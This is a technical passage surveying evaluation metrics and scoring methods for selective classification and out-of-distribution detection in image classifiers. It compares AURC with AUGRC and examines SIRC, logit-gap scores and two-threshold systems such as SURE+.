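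### The risk–coverage curve and AUGRC

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the cut-off falls and the system accepts more inputs. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the area under this curve (AURC) gives too much weight to a few confident errors. They propose generalised risk instead:

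- Selective risk = accepted errors / accepted inputs
- Generalised risk = accepted errors / all inputs

A classifier receives five inputs and gets three right. The other two are an accordion and a wolf that it labels "dog". Score A's ranking, from highest to lowest, is wrong, right, right, right, wrong. Score B's ranking is right, wrong, wrong, right, right.

| Inputs accepted | A: selective risk | A: generalised risk | B: selective risk | B: generalised risk |
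|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Averaging each selective-risk column gives an AURC of 0.50 for A and 0.41 for B. B scores better on this measure even though it ranks a right answer above a wrong one in only two of six pairs, compared with three for A. A's top-ranked answer is an error, which makes its risk 100% in the first row and is still counted in the rows below.

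The area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) reverses the verdict. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives 0.20 for A and 0.24 for B. For a classifier with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

With a = 0.6 and an AUROC of 50%, the first term for A is 0.12 and the second is 0.08. The first term falls as the detector ranks errors better, and the second depends only on how many errors there are. AUGRC always falls when either the ranking or the accuracy improves and the other stays fixed, while the example shows that AURC does not always do so. AUGRC is also easy to interpret, as the share of all inputs that are undetected errors, averaged over coverage levels.

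When Traub and colleagues re-ranked 13 scores on the six datasets used by Jaeger and colleagues, the top three changed on five datasets. On CIFAR-10, a few confident errors out of 446 gave the better AURC to the system with lower accuracy and worse ranking. The misclassified images in those few cases were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC can magnify the effect of mistakes in the test labels.

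AURC's emphasis on errors among the most confident answers is less of a flaw for someone who plans to accept only those answers. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant range in such cases. They keep selective risk for judging a system at a threshold its user has already chosen.

### Can one score do both jobs?

Xia and Bouganis tried to add information about novelty to MSP without losing what MSP reveals about errors. Their method, SIRC, combines MSP, written m, with a second value v that tends to be lower for new classes, such as the negative of ViM's residual:

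S(x) = −(1 − m) · (1 + exp((a − v)/σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of v over ID images, and a is three standard deviations below the average of v. For a typical image the exponential is only about 0.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on MSP. If v is five standard deviations below average, the exponential rises to 7.4, and an image with 90% confidence scores as low as a typical image with 20% confidence.

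At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, SIRC with the residual reduced the share of images from new classes that the ResNet-50 accepted from 43.3% to 35.0%. The share of errors accepted stayed at 52.1%. But SIRC did no better than MSP on the new classes most similar to the known ones.

Its record under covariate shift is mixed. In Shin and Kim's 385 tests of error detection, the same version matched or beat MSP's AUROC in 215 and fell 3.9 points short in the worst case. Shin and Kim also explain why so few additions to MSP help. Comparing an image's features with training images of the predicted class, instead of with all training images, improved a feature-based score by 5.6 points when they used that score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with MSP, which already contained most of that information. Their combined score, CANARY, avoids this duplication,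 but they didn't test it on new classes.

Liang, Peng and Sun show another weakness of using a single softmax score. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive constant never changes its answers, but it can change which answers look most reliable. For example, two images with logits (3, 1, 1) and (1.8, 0, −10) have MSPs of 0.79 and 0.86, but after multiplication by four, the first image has the higher MSP. The gap between the top two logits is 2 for the first image and 1.8 for the second, and no positive multiplier can reverse that order. Liang, Peng and Sun therefore propose scores based on such gaps. They leave open how to choose a threshold, which is the harder problem when a system has two thresholds.

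### Two scores and two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue that a single number can hardly serve both purposes. Their system accepts an answer only if a novelty score exceeds one threshold and an error score, normally MSP, exceeds another. They judge it with two measures:

- DS-F1 is the best F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the number of right answers accepted divided by the number of all ID images.
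- DS-AURC takes the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of coverage, then averages over coverage.

Because recall counts all ID images, even a perfect detector can't reach 100%. For a classifier with 77.3% accuracy, the ceiling is 87.2%.

Two thresholds can't do worse than one on these measures, since setting one of them low enough to accept everything leaves the other score in charge. The size of the gain is therefore the only thing the experiments can reveal. The table shows the best F1 in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with near- and far-OOD images as the new classes. SURE+ is a training method from the same paper:

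| Training and scores | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP alone | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| Ordinary, best single score | 67.4 | 58.0 |
| Ordinary, MSP with the best second score | 67.7 | 59.2 |
| SURE+, MSP alone | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| SURE+, MSP with the best second score | 70.8 | 64.8 |

With ordinary training, adding the second score improves on the best single score by almost nothing for near-OOD images and by about one point for far-OOD images. These figures are optimistic because the second score and the thresholds were chosen because they worked best on the test images.

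The threshold search also seems to have missed good pairs. An answer has to pass both checks, so it shouldn't matter which score is used for novelty and which for errors. But when Li, Sha and colleagues used MSP for novelty and ViM for errors, instead of the reverse, near-OOD DS-F1 fell from 67.5% to 47.3%. They attribute this to ViM's weakness as an error score, but the rule they define can't produce that drop.

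SURE+ makes a bigger difference than the second threshold. It trains the network on blends of training images and on images mixed with textures, steers training toward solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and uses a running average of the weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, which accounts for part of the gain in F1. MSP's AUROC for detecting new classes also rose, from 80.8% to 82.1% on near-OOD images and from 79.3% to 83.0% on far-OOD ones.

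SURE+ raised the ImageNet accuracy of a large pre-trained transformer from 86.9% to 88.5%. With ReAct as the novelty score, it also raised DS-F1 from 76.8% to 78.0% on near-OOD images and from 85.3% to 87.1% on far-OOD images. However, a simpler augmentation method with the Mahalanobis score had the best (lowest) near-OOD DS-AURC, at 139.8 compared with 144.7 for the best SURE+ combination (both values multiplied by 1,000).

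### What the second threshold costs

A second threshold is only useful if someone can set it before the new classes appear. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct with CIFAR-10 as the new classes, then tested them on handwritten digits. The figures are F1 in per cent:

| Scores | Thresholds chosen in advance | Best thresholds for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
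| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using two scores worked better than using one in both columns, but beat ReAct by less than two points. Choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of novelty made the result 5.9 points worse. The best MSP threshold for the digits was 0.37, but the one chosen in advance was 0.93. Dang and colleagues found a similar problem with runtime monitors, where examples of other threats were a poor guide to the threat that occurred. A user of SIRC can at least choose the settings and the threshold from labelled ID images alone.

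The two-threshold rule is also less different from a single score than it appears. Once the thresholds are fixed, the following score with a cut-off of 0 makes essentially the same decisions:

S(x) = min(novelty score − its threshold, error score − its threshold)

What matters is whether the second score carries information that the first one lacks, and for near-OOD images it carries very little.

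Separate scores have a practical advantage that F1 and AURC don't measure. An operator could consider adding a class when an image fails the novelty check, and could send the image to someone who knows the existing classes when it fails the error check. This works only if the novelty check responds to new classes and not to new styles, which Li, Sha and colleagues' tests can't establish because they contain no covariate-shifted images.

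Adding such images could easily make the second threshold harmful, because an extra check can only reject more answers. In Averly and Chao's experiments, ViM accepted fewer than half of the renditions that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. If ViM were the novelty check at that threshold, it would reject more than half of those correct answers, however good the error score was. The user could lower ViM's threshold to keep them, but more new objects would then pass the check, and the user would need labelled renditions to know how far to lower it.
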